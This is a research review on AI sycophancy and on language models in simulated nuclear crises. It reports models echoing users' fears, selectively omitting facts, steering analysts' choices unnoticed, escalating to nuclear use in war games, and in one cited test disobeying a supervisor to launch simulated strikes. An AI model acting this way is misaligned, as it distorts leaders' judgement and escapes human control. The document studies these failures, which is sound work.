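In 2025 OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Later results suggest that the effect depends on what the notes contain. Jain and colleagues drew their profiles from ordinary use, while Bensal and colleagues planted a false belief directly relevant to the question. The models relied heavily on the notes whether they were true or false. When the stored belief was correct, it fixed 72% to 87% of the models' initial mistakes on the moral dilemmas.

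*PersistBench* (2026) identifies three kinds of stored information that can lead a model to agree with its user, namely strong beliefs, details of the user's identity and claims of expertise. Its questions were objective and did not ask for the user's point of view, yet models still mirrored the user's stored views. A leader who leaves a fear out of a question could therefore still get an answer shaped by an earlier conversation.

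### When does adapting to a user become sycophancy?

A good advisor considers what a leader knows and may reasonably speak more gently to someone who is frightened. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call a reply sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must have given a cue, such as a belief or a leading question. The reply must shift toward that cue. Finally, the shift must make the reply a worse account of the evidence, for example by leaving a premise unexamined, overstating confidence or omitting relevant alternatives.

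Under this rule, a reply can be sycophantic even if every statement in it is true. An advisor that mentions four alarms and omits six quiet indicators because the president sounded worried meets all three conditions. An advisor that would have omitted them for any reader doesn't meet the second condition, although its report is just as misleading. Telling the two apart requires knowing what each would have said if the president hadn't sounded worried. People must also judge whether the reply got worse, and Li and colleagues have so far tried the rule on only 48 examples. The Bayesian definitions are more exact, but they require a stated probability, and an advisor can leave its probability unchanged while filling the text around it with alarming facts.

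In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object to the term "sycophancy". It means seeking someone's approval, but none of the evaluations they reviewed measured how people perceived the model's behaviour. For tests without human judgments, they recommend a more modest term such as "agreeableness bias". The choice of term makes little difference to leaders, because an answer biased toward a leader's fears does harm whether or not the leader sees it as flattery. Users may also be poor judges of this bias, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues frequently described agreeable models as "objective" or "fair".

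More importantly in practice, they also object that asking a model "Are you sure?" can't distinguish one that defers to the user from one that is unreliable under any change of wording. The methods also measure different things. A single study found sycophancy rates of about 1% and 41% for GPT-5.2, so calling a model "41% sycophantic" would mean little without the task and the context.

### Premises, omissions and pushback

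Three forms of agreement are especially dangerous for a leader in a crisis. The first is accepting a frightening premise. If a leader asks how to respond to the attack a rival is preparing, a model can give sensible advice about shelters and alerts without questioning whether an attack is coming. In an earlier version of the *Science* paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) note that a reply that offers only suggestions can implicitly affirm the user's view, and report that their results held when they counted implicit affirmation. Vennemeyer and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B questions that included a tentative false belief, such as that a secret military base lies under Denver's airport. The model agreed with the false belief in 49.8% of its answers, though in this test they did not check whether it could have answered correctly on its own. The memory tests on GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are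 the closest measurements on newer models.

A model's choice of which facts to mention is harder to measure. Jain and colleagues asked students how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. When the model had access to the students' conversations, its explanations moved toward those views by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only where it could accurately infer them. The study tested only two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, replies from a model they had made agreeable were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or discuss that person's perspective. In a crisis between states, the other person is the rival government, whose own fears may explain its actions. Neither study gave a model a fixed set of facts and counted those it left out, which is the measurement a leader would most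 need.

Researchers have spent longer studying how models give way under pushback, but much of the evidence is old. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a 2023 study in which absurd objections misled ChatGPT on 22% to more than 70% of the questions it had first answered correctly, depending on the test. In another 2023 study, challenging models' answers reduced accuracy in all ten models tested. These rates may not apply to current models. Pushback can also improve an answer, so a 2025 test of three models counted changes toward the truth separately from changes away from it. Jain and colleagues report that models in that test agreed more often when users put their view in the opening question than when they raised it after the model had answered. A leader who begins with "I think they are about to attack" may therefore get less resistance than one who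 asks for an estimate and then argues with it.

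## Experiments on whether agreeable AI advice changes decisions

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether an agreeable chatbot pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Results from a mathematical model and a laboratory puzzle suggest that it makes people more certain without making them better informed. In the largest experiment on actual choices, such a chatbot drew people with opposite inclinations closer together.

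### How agreement can mislead a perfect reasoner

Some people have become convinced of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this happens only when people reason poorly, by modelling a user who applies Bayes' rule without error.

In the model, a claim is either true or false, and the user starts out thinking both are equally likely. Each round begins with the user stating an opinion in proportion to their belief, so a user who is 70% sure of the claim asserts it 70% of the time. The chatbot then draws two new facts, each of which points toward the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it otherwise, and reports one of them. The user updates their belief, assuming that the chatbot picked the fact at random and reported it correctly.

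Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations with a chatbot that mixes impartial and sycophantic replies. A sycophantic reply is whichever answer best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent a fact. The researchers varied the sycophantic share from 0 to 100%. At each level they simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted those in which the user became at least 99% sure of a false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it reached one half when all of them were.

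Each reply has a likelihood ratio of 3/2, the same as a red poker chip in Zlotnick's example, so a user who starts at even odds becomes 99% confident in one side once it has twelve more replies than the other. An impartial chatbot would support the false claim in 40% of its replies. But if a user keeps asserting the false claim and more than about one reply in six is sycophantic, most replies will support it and the user's error will tend to grow.

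Chandra and colleagues then barred the chatbot from inventing facts. Fewer users came to believe the false claim, but some still did, because the chatbot could choose which of two true facts to report. At least one of the two favours the false claim 64% of the time, so the error tends to grow once about 42% of replies are sycophantic. An intelligence file offers much more choice. With ten facts, at least one would favour the false claim more than 99% of the time, and the threshold would fall back to about one reply in six. A chatbot that reported only true facts would then mislead its user almost as badly as one that made them up.

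Chandra and colleagues estimated that 50% to 70% of real models' replies are sycophantic. They took that figure from tests in which users disputed answers about medicine and mathematics, so it may be a poor guide to conversations about a rival's intentions.

In another set of simulations, warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also made them far less likely to become convinced of the falsehood. These users estimated how sycophantic the chatbot was as well as whether the claim was true. Their risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, but it fell at higher rates because they soon noticed the pattern. Selected true facts misled them more often than invented ones did, probably because selection was harder to detect.

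Bayes' rule limits how often an informed user can be misled. If someone correctly understands where the evidence comes from, evidence that favours a falsehood by 99 to 1 will turn up at most one time in 99. A user who starts at even odds will become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the degrees of sycophancy the user thought possible. The high rates in the first simulations depend on users believing that the chatbot is impartial.

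The simulated users also had no other source of information, while a leader has cables, colleagues and newspapers. But the simulation may understate the danger, because its users raise a possibility only as often as they believe it. A simulated user who thought an attack 5% likely would mention it in one message in twenty, and the chatbot would mostly reinforce the belief that no attack was coming. A worried leader may mention an attack in every message because it would be terrible, even while thinking it improbable. Eight more replies suggesting that an attack is coming than suggesting it isn't would then raise that leader's estimate from 5% to over 50%.

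### Surer, but no closer to the rule

Batista and Griffiths make a mathematical argument similar to that of Chandra and colleagues, and they also tested it on people. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Wason gave participants the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "even numbers that go up by two" and proposed triples that fitted, such as 8-10-12. Wason's rule was that the numbers increased, so these triples always fitted it too and never exposed the mistake. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), only 6 of Wason's 29 participants got the rule right on their first attempt, although 21 eventually found it.

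Testing examples that fit a guess is often sensible, and Batista and Griffiths note that it is close to the best strategy when the thing sought is rare. It fails when the guess is narrower than the truth. A leader who suspects that a rival is moving troops to prepare an attack faces a similar problem if the rival moves troops for many reasons, because each new movement fits the suspicion.

In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers had to be even, and a chatbot supplied the examples. Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned 557 participants to one of five versions of the chatbot, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Participants saw 2-4-6 and then two more sequences. After each sequence, they stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100.

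| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Examples that broke the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instruction except to praise and validate | 11.8% |
| Examples that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default behaviour, with no instruction on examples | 5.9% |

People using the default chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as those who saw random examples, but their confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guesses. The default chatbot had no instruction to agree, so its ordinary behavior was enough to produce the effect.

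Examples that contradicted the guess also worked only half as well as random examples, and the difference between them and examples that fitted the guess was too small to be statistically reliable. An advisor that argues against whatever the leader thinks still chooses its evidence based on the leader's opinion, and this result suggests that a fair sample of the evidence would be more useful.

The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so it cannot show that people would have done better alone. Participants had no reason to care about the rule, and the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes for $1.10. In the random group, 16% dropped out before the final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group that saw only confirming examples, so the comparison of confidence is less reliable.

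### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026 and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of thirty that economists had assembled for an earlier study. The set included investing money, sharing it with a stranger, estimating a tax bill, forecasting the stock market and judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

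Participants read about each decision and said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions immediately. Before the others, they talked for about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, starting from a draft message that mentioned their leaning. One version of the chatbot had instructions meant to imitate ChatGPT. A second had the same instructions but was also told to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

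Conlon and Schwardmann had another language model check the conversations against a list of 201 arguments. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and it was agreeable and flattering on all thirty tasks. If participants had taken its responses at face value, those leaning in opposite directions should have ended up further apart.

Without a chatbot, the average choices of the two groups differed by 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how widely choices vary). Talking to the ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. In the table, a participant leaning "up" favoured the larger amount or the higher number.

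| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in choices of people leaning up | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change in choices of people leaning down | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap between them | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The extra sycophancy removed most of the convergence, but it did not push the groups further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the effect was at least marginally significant in only 10. Only one task, which asked how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a marginally significant effect in the other direction.

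Contrary to the result, 82% of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields predicted that the chatbot would make choices diverge. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that their survey drew attention to sycophancy before the experts made their predictions, which may have made them more pessimistic.

An unusually restrained chatbot probably does not explain the result. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including several released in 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about three-quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment. The researchers found no trend toward greater sycophancy since 2024. Participants rated the more sycophantic version as slightly less useful, whereas people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred agreeable replies. Users may therefore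 like agreement only up to a point.

### Do users discount flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann think people expect a chatbot to take their side and discount its advice accordingly. Suppose users expect about five supporting arguments for every three opposing ones. A reply with that mixture shouldn't make them more confident, and a reply with four of each counts against their leaning. After users discount the expected slant, the remaining information about the decision is much the same whichever way they were leaning, so it draws people on both sides toward the same answer. The more sycophantic chatbot gave about three supporting arguments for each opposing one. Participants did not know its instructions had changed, so they apparently discounted only the usual slant and were influenced by some of the extra.

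Several results support this account indirectly. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. Choices converged more when it stated more facts and gave a larger share of opposing arguments. People who used AI at least weekly, and so had more experience of its manner, converged more than people who used it less often. However, a chatbot could also have helped people who had misunderstood the task.

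The account seems to conflict with Enke's experiment, in which many people failed to correct for missing numbers even though they knew the selection rule. One difference may be that the ordinary chatbot still devoted 38% of its arguments to the other side, which may have worked like the reminder that helped Enke's participants. A folder containing only alarms would have no such reminder.

In the first simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a trusting user would move toward their original leaning after even a few replies. Conlon and Schwardmann's result is evidence against that model of the user. It is much weaker evidence about long conversations, because their participants received only four or five replies per decision, while the simulated user needed at least twelve to become 99% sure.

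Other experiments on sycophancy reached gloomier conclusions partly because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues found that an agreeable AI left people less willing to repair a quarrel than one that challenged them, but Conlon and Schwardmann point out that this doesn't show how either compares with using no AI. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 experiment by Rathje and colleagues on divisive political issues, stressing its finding that sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the same experiment but stress that standard chatbots had no effect, and that only those given explicit instructions sometimes shifted attitudes. Ordinary assistants may therefore do less damage than versions tuned to please, which is relevant to any government that commissions its own.

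### Analysts who adopted the agent's position

People can also take their opinions from an AI advisor. In the 2026 Anthropic study *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs analyses, and then recommended whether to expand or end the program.

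The work in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) involved four analytical decisions on which competent people could differ: whether to measure output per hectare or per unit of cost, which of two methods to use for comparing farms, which farms to include, and whether large farms should count for more. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and participants did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

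Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most showed little sign of noticing the agent's influence. When justifying their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The agent's assigned position on the recommendation itself had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The four earlier decisions largely determined the recommendation. Using only the coin flips for those four decisions, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An AI could therefore influence a warning assessment through choices about what to count, without arguing that an attack was coming.

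Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also had good reason to trust it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI contained serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. Many participants probably had not formed an opinion before the agent gave its own. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account, notes that the agent stated its position first on 77% of decisions. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched to its side.

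The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice in under 4% of trials, which makes them look much more resistant. But they had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and their question, whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, had a definite answer. Judging a rival's intentions is more like the farming analysis, because the evidence rarely settles the question.

The study is limited because it used one task with synthetic data and told its agent to take sides. Its participants knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience. However, an agent without such instructions is not neutral either. KIberblick reports that it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If many analysts used that agent, they would tend to agree with one another for a reason unrelated to the evidence.

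People can also follow an AI toward a worse choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisors about purchases and emotional problems. Some advisors had secret instructions to promote an inferior option, which multiplied participants' odds of preferring that option by roughly five to eight. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called those advisors helpful.

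### How echo and deference could form a loop

Echo and deference could form a loop in an office where the leader and the staff use the same system. The leader's opinion would shape the model's answers (echo), which would then shape the opinions of the people using it (deference).

Suppose a president tells an AI advisor that an attack is coming, and the advisor leans toward that view. The system records the president's concern. When an analyst later uses the same system to prepare the morning assessment, it favours slightly more alarming choices about which indicators to count and what to compare them with. The analyst finds these choices reasonable, adopts them and explains them in their own words, without mentioning the AI. The president reads the assessment as the independent judgment of an experienced officer, becomes more worried and tells the AI so in their next conversation.

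If the president started with an estimate of 5% and gave the advisor's answer and the analyst's assessment a likelihood ratio of 3 each, the estimate would rise to 32%. But the answer and the assessment would both have come from the president's own fear, much as the three warning screens of November 1979 all showed the output of one computer.

*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave AI agents the same numbers with different descriptions. The agents were most likely to reach an affirmative conclusion when the description made that conclusion agree with their existing beliefs, and least likely when it made the conclusion conflict with them. An AI advisor might therefore be more likely to confirm a leader's fear of a rival if it already regarded the rival as aggressive, and less likely if it did not.

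The loop remains a hypothesis because none of these experiments tested both halves together. Fear would grow only if each pass through the loop added to it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, one conversation removed about a fifth of the gap between people with opposite leanings. If each later conversation removed a fifth of the remaining gap, three conversations would roughly halve it, and the loop would calm a leader.

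### From volunteers to heads of government

None of the volunteers or analysts in these experiments had power over a war. The participants most like leaders were the 976 managers in *Beyond Black Boxes*, a randomised experiment on AI help with business strategy. Experienced managers produced better work and did not become overconfident, but highly educated managers became more confident even though their work did not improve. Many heads of government are both experienced and highly educated, so it is unclear which finding would apply to them.

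Higher stakes could make agreeable advice either less or more likely to change a leader's decision. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants mostly decided what to do with a few dollars, or answered hypothetical questions. A president might read an answer about war far more carefully. But a president might act on much less than the 99% certainty that Chandra and colleagues used as their threshold, since an alert can make sense at a probability of 2%.

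Time pressure probably makes this worse. The volunteers had only three minutes, but they were considering one simple problem that they had just passed a quiz on. The analysts had an hour, yet on 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, according to KIberblick. A leader with several urgent problems has less attention for what an answer leaves out.

Staff can challenge a bad AI answer, but they can also hide its source. Conlon and Schwardmann's volunteers could discount flattery because they knew they were talking to a chatbot that had just heard their opinion. A leader who reads a staff paper may not know that an AI shaped it, or that the AI had a record of the leader's views, and so has no reason to discount flattery in the same way.

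Expertise may do little to protect staff from being swayed by AI advice. The Transmitter describes an older experiment in which a manipulated listing price influenced experienced estate agents as strongly as students, though the agents largely denied it. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced the AI agent's influence on the 50 practitioners. By contrast, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that, among 20 professionals using an AI agent, experts more often broke the task down and scrutinised the results, though they finished less of it. Both AI studies are too small to settle the matter.

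Leaders are also more attached to their positions than the volunteers were, who had formed their leanings minutes earlier and lost nothing by changing them. A president who has publicly warned of an attack may lose support by backing down, and so might seize on the supporting arguments and ignore the rest. Leaders used to flattery from subordinates might expect it from a chatbot too and discount its agreement, unless they think a machine has no reason to please.

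The evidence on deference therefore applies better to real crises than the evidence on spirals. An intelligence analyst working with an AI agent on an ambiguous question is in much the same position as the 50 practitioners, whereas a president is less likely to spend a hundred rounds alone with a chatbot. The best available evidence suggests that a short conversation with an ordinary assistant has a small moderating effect. The main reason to doubt that this extends to leaders is their attachment to positions they have taken publicly.

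Direct evidence would have to come from serving or former officials. Each would read the same ambiguous file, write down a probability of attack, and then work with no AI, with an AI that did not know their view, or with one that did. Researchers would record the revised probability and the action chosen, and repeat the exercise over several days so the AI could build a record of each official's opinions. In another version, only the staff would use the AI, and the official would see only their report. War games can create the pressure of a crisis, but those in which a language model plays the leader cannot show how advice changes a human leader's beliefs.

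## Language models in simulated international crises

War games can still show how a language model's own tendencies affect its advice in a crisis. Some models may tend toward alarm or calm regardless of who is asking. Others may echo the fear or calm that a leader expresses.

Suppose an intelligence file supports a 10% chance of attack, but an AI advisor gives a worried leader an estimate of 30%. If the advisor would also give 30% to a leader who thought an attack unlikely, the model is overestimating the risk regardless of the leader's view. If it would give that second leader 3%, it is shifting its estimate toward what each leader already believes. The worried leader cannot tell which is happening from the 30% estimate alone.

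Hiding the leader's opinion from the model stops the model from echoing it but does not correct a lean in its own estimates. To correct a lean, staff could compare the model's past estimates with what happened, or ask a model from another developer. A second model helps less against an echo, because it may echo the same leader.

### Measuring lean and echo separately

In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) measured both in six recent models, using 220 questions with no correct answer. They first made each model choose a side six times per question to find which side it favoured. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked for help as a user who leaned one way and as a user who leaned the other. Two other models scored the replies from −4 to +4, with positive scores for replies that favoured the tested model's chosen side.

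The model's lean is the average of the two scores, and its echo is half the difference between them. A model that scores +4 with a user who shares its view and −4 with one who doesn't has a lean of 0 and an echo of 4. If it scores +4 with both, it has a lean of 4 and no echo.

On 50 public policy questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Mistral's Ministral 14B mostly followed the user, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own view more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the same questions, compared with 4% for Sonnet.

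A model can have its own lean and still echo the user. Ministral's replies matched the user's politics almost perfectly, yet Pradhan and colleagues could identify the model's own lean from its internal activity with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. A lean can also show in what a reply criticises. Across all the topics, models criticised the user's position one-sidedly in 46% of replies when their unstated lean opposed it and in 16% when their lean matched it. The replies rarely mentioned that the model had a view.

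None of these questions asked how likely an attack was, and each type of request used a single English template. But six models given the same questions behaved in three different ways, so it is unwise to generalize about how language models respond to a leader's opinion.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the best-known crisis study of that year, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities.

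The models used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. Claude used them in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser move, and a rule that randomly made some moves more extreme turned it into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

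GPT-5.2's behavior varied the most between situations. It used nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. Payne attributes the difference to time pressure but acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines. Those scenarios also had some of the most frightening briefings.

In one of them, the briefing stated that intelligence agencies had "high confidence" that the opponent was in the final stages of preparing a nuclear strike. It added that failing to strike first "means certain destruction". The players received this conclusion as a fact, whereas KGB officers had to search for signs of such an attack. A model that then attacked may not have been inclined toward war. In one game Claude questioned the premise, writing that both sides "may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning", and it de-escalated.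 Payne did not run the same scenario with reassuring intelligence, so nobody can tell how much of the violence the briefing caused.

The scoring also rewarded escalation. Territory moved toward whichever side had taken the more extreme action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A threat to destroy cities earned its full value only once someone had used a nuclear weapon, which gave players a reason to use one. The models saw the results of earlier turns but not the numerical values of their options.

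Payne replies to a related objection, that the Cold War flavour of the briefings had primed the models, by arguing that primed models should have behaved alike, and these did not. In a scenario about keeping allies loyal, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities within 16 turns. This is good evidence that the models have different tendencies, but much weaker evidence that nuclear use was common because of the models, since every game used the same scoring.

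### When the game's goal changes

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game that went differently. Both are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Their AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu.

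In the first version, the two states staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

Researchers and analysts have offered three explanations for why AI players escalate. Payne attributes it to the models themselves. The analysts Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie point to the models' training text, which contains a lot of deterrence theory and much less about how crises wind down. League and Dawson suspect the goals that a game sets, but they ran each version only a few times and say that they cannot tell which explanation is right. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one fixed version of a model, changing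 only whether the game supplies a goal and whether it supplies a menu of moves.

Repeating a game many times with the same model would not be enough. League and Dawson compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer.

Their suspicion matters for advice as well as for games, because an advisor's goal usually comes from the leader. A leader who asks how to settle a dispute on favourable terms gives the model an objective much like Red's. The resulting advice could be aggressive even if the model had no bias toward war and did not echo the leader's beliefs about the enemy.

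### A cautious artificial Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 game at George Mason University's National Security Institute in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers. The AI player was unusually restrained. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard, and the game ran for five turns covering about a day.

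Playing Russia in a simulated crisis, ChatGPT used armed coast guard ships to block a Norwegian boarding party, banned some oil exports, invented a legal justification and staged media footage. It never made a nuclear threat. Specialists on Russia found its moves recognisable but too logical and measured. They thought it lacked the real leadership's volatility and the deep suspicion that leads Russia's leaders to see hostility in well-meant Western actions.

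The organisers' instructions explain part of the player's restraint, because they included a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. In Payne's game, the rules rewarded escalation and the players escalated. The two games also differed in model, scenario and opponent, so the contrast only suggests that the rules mattered.

Leaders could become complacent if their staff predicted a rival's behaviour with a language model that simulated the rival without its suspicion. In 1984, such a simulation of the Soviet Union would have supported American estimates that Soviet leaders did not really fear an attack.

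### Do human players escalate too?

High rates of escalation would reveal little about AI if people playing the same game escalated as often. Payne's study had no human players, and League and Dawson note that war games push people toward action more than real crises do. The main comparison with experts, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), is now old. In it, 107 national security experts, in 21 teams, played the president's advisers in a fictional crisis between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then simulated whole teams, including their discussions, in 80 games for each set-up.

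Each game offered 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of them about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 8. With only 21 human teams, real differences could easily have gone undetected. In the first of two moves, the simulated teams were more likely to escalate than the experts, and GPT-3.5 tended to let a new AI weapon fire automatically. The second move showed no clear pattern.

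Lamparth and colleagues also changed the simulated advisers' personalities. Making all of them pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their recommendations, and their discussions had a "farcical harmony". So these models had a tendency that the descriptions of the players did not change. But those players were only characters in a simulated meeting, and the same models might still have deferred to a president who, as the user, told them directly what to expect.

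### Models that advise

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues told eight models that they were advisors and asked each to recommend one action per scenario, a very different job from that of Payne's players. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the 151 scenarios concerned escalation, with five options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use.

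Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers to these scenarios. The models recommended threatening nuclear use more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Some of the gap between its results arises because one study counted whole games and the other counted single answers. A model that chose nuclear use 2% of the time would launch at least one nuclear strike in about 20% of 11-turn games, the average length of Payne's deadline games. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in all of its deadline games. The studies differed in their scenarios as well as in the model's role, but a model's record as a player is evidently a poor guide to what it would recommend as an advisor.

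On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and a good advisor would take them into account.

They also came closer than the war games to testing whether models echo leaders' fears. In some versions of each scenario, they added a sentence in which analysts called the situation a threat to national survival, followed by one such as "Some decision makers are advocating for using a strategic nuclear strike." Together, the two sentences raised the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points in DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 in GPT-5.2 and 4.1 in GLM-4.7. The other five models showed no significant change.

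Some of that increase may be reasonable, since an advisor should respond to evidence such as analysts' assessments. Jensen and colleagues always added the two sentences together, so the separate effect of the decision makers' opinion is unknown. They also did not write a version in which decision makers doubted the threat and urged patience.

### Which country, and whose side?

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) examined both kinds of influence in legal analysis of conflicts. The researchers gave seven models pairs of accounts of an attack, identical except that the attacker and the victim were swapped, and had another model judge which country the answers favoured. Among the pairs of answers about Iran and Israel that favoured either country, 89% favoured Israel. Some of this imbalance may have come from the judge model, whose verdicts on a smaller sample were less lopsided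 when the researchers hid the countries' names.

The researchers then had the user claim to be a law student from one of the two countries. The models scored between 0.03 and 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 would mean that every answer moved toward the user's country. Only one result was statistically significant. In this test, the models' own leanings were much clearer than any shift toward the user's country.

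That should not reassure a leader who shares opinions freely. A user's nationality is only a hint about what they believe. When the user stated a view, three of the six models that Pradhan and colleagues tested followed it. Wang and colleagues similarly found that a plain "I believe" moved models more than a claim to be an expert.

### Recognising a game

A model may also behave differently because it can tell that the crisis is not real. The models in Payne's games read about turns, territory scores and "fighting power", which would not appear in a real intelligence file. Claude justified one threat against enemy cities by citing "my role as aggressor" and an "instruction" in the briefing, as if it were following a script. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic war games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened earlier, which suggests that the model was reproducing the historical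 record.

Human players also know they are in a game, but those who take risks in it may become more cautious when lives depend on their decisions. There is no comparable reason to expect this of a model. A more realistic test would have no score and would give the model the kind of documents it would handle at work.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, and Payne expected newer versions to soon replace the three models he tested. Still, escalation has appeared in several generations of models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 test of 12 models in which some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. In that test, better reasoning did not reduce the risk. The exact rates will date quickly, but researchers can repeat the tests because Payne has published his materials, as have Jensen and colleagues.

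### The experiment nobody has run

None of these crisis studies reversed what a leader believed about the enemy while keeping the evidence the same.

| Study | The model's role | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Player: leader of either state | Opponent, scenario and deadline |
| League and Dawson | Player: leaders of both states | Red's weapons and goal |
| Wolfe | Player: the Russian government | Nothing, in a single game |
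| Lamparth and colleagues | Player: a team advising the president | Weapon, crew training, China's response, advisers' traits and the president's priorities |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advisor | Country advised and added warnings |

The most needed experiment on AI advisors would give a model the same ambiguous file from a leader who expects an attack, from one who doubts it and from one who gives no opinion. Each time, the model would give a probability of attack and a recommendation. The experiment would be cheap because it requires no human players. The leader's goal would have to stay the same throughout, since League and Dawson's third game suggests that changing the goal could change the advice by itself.

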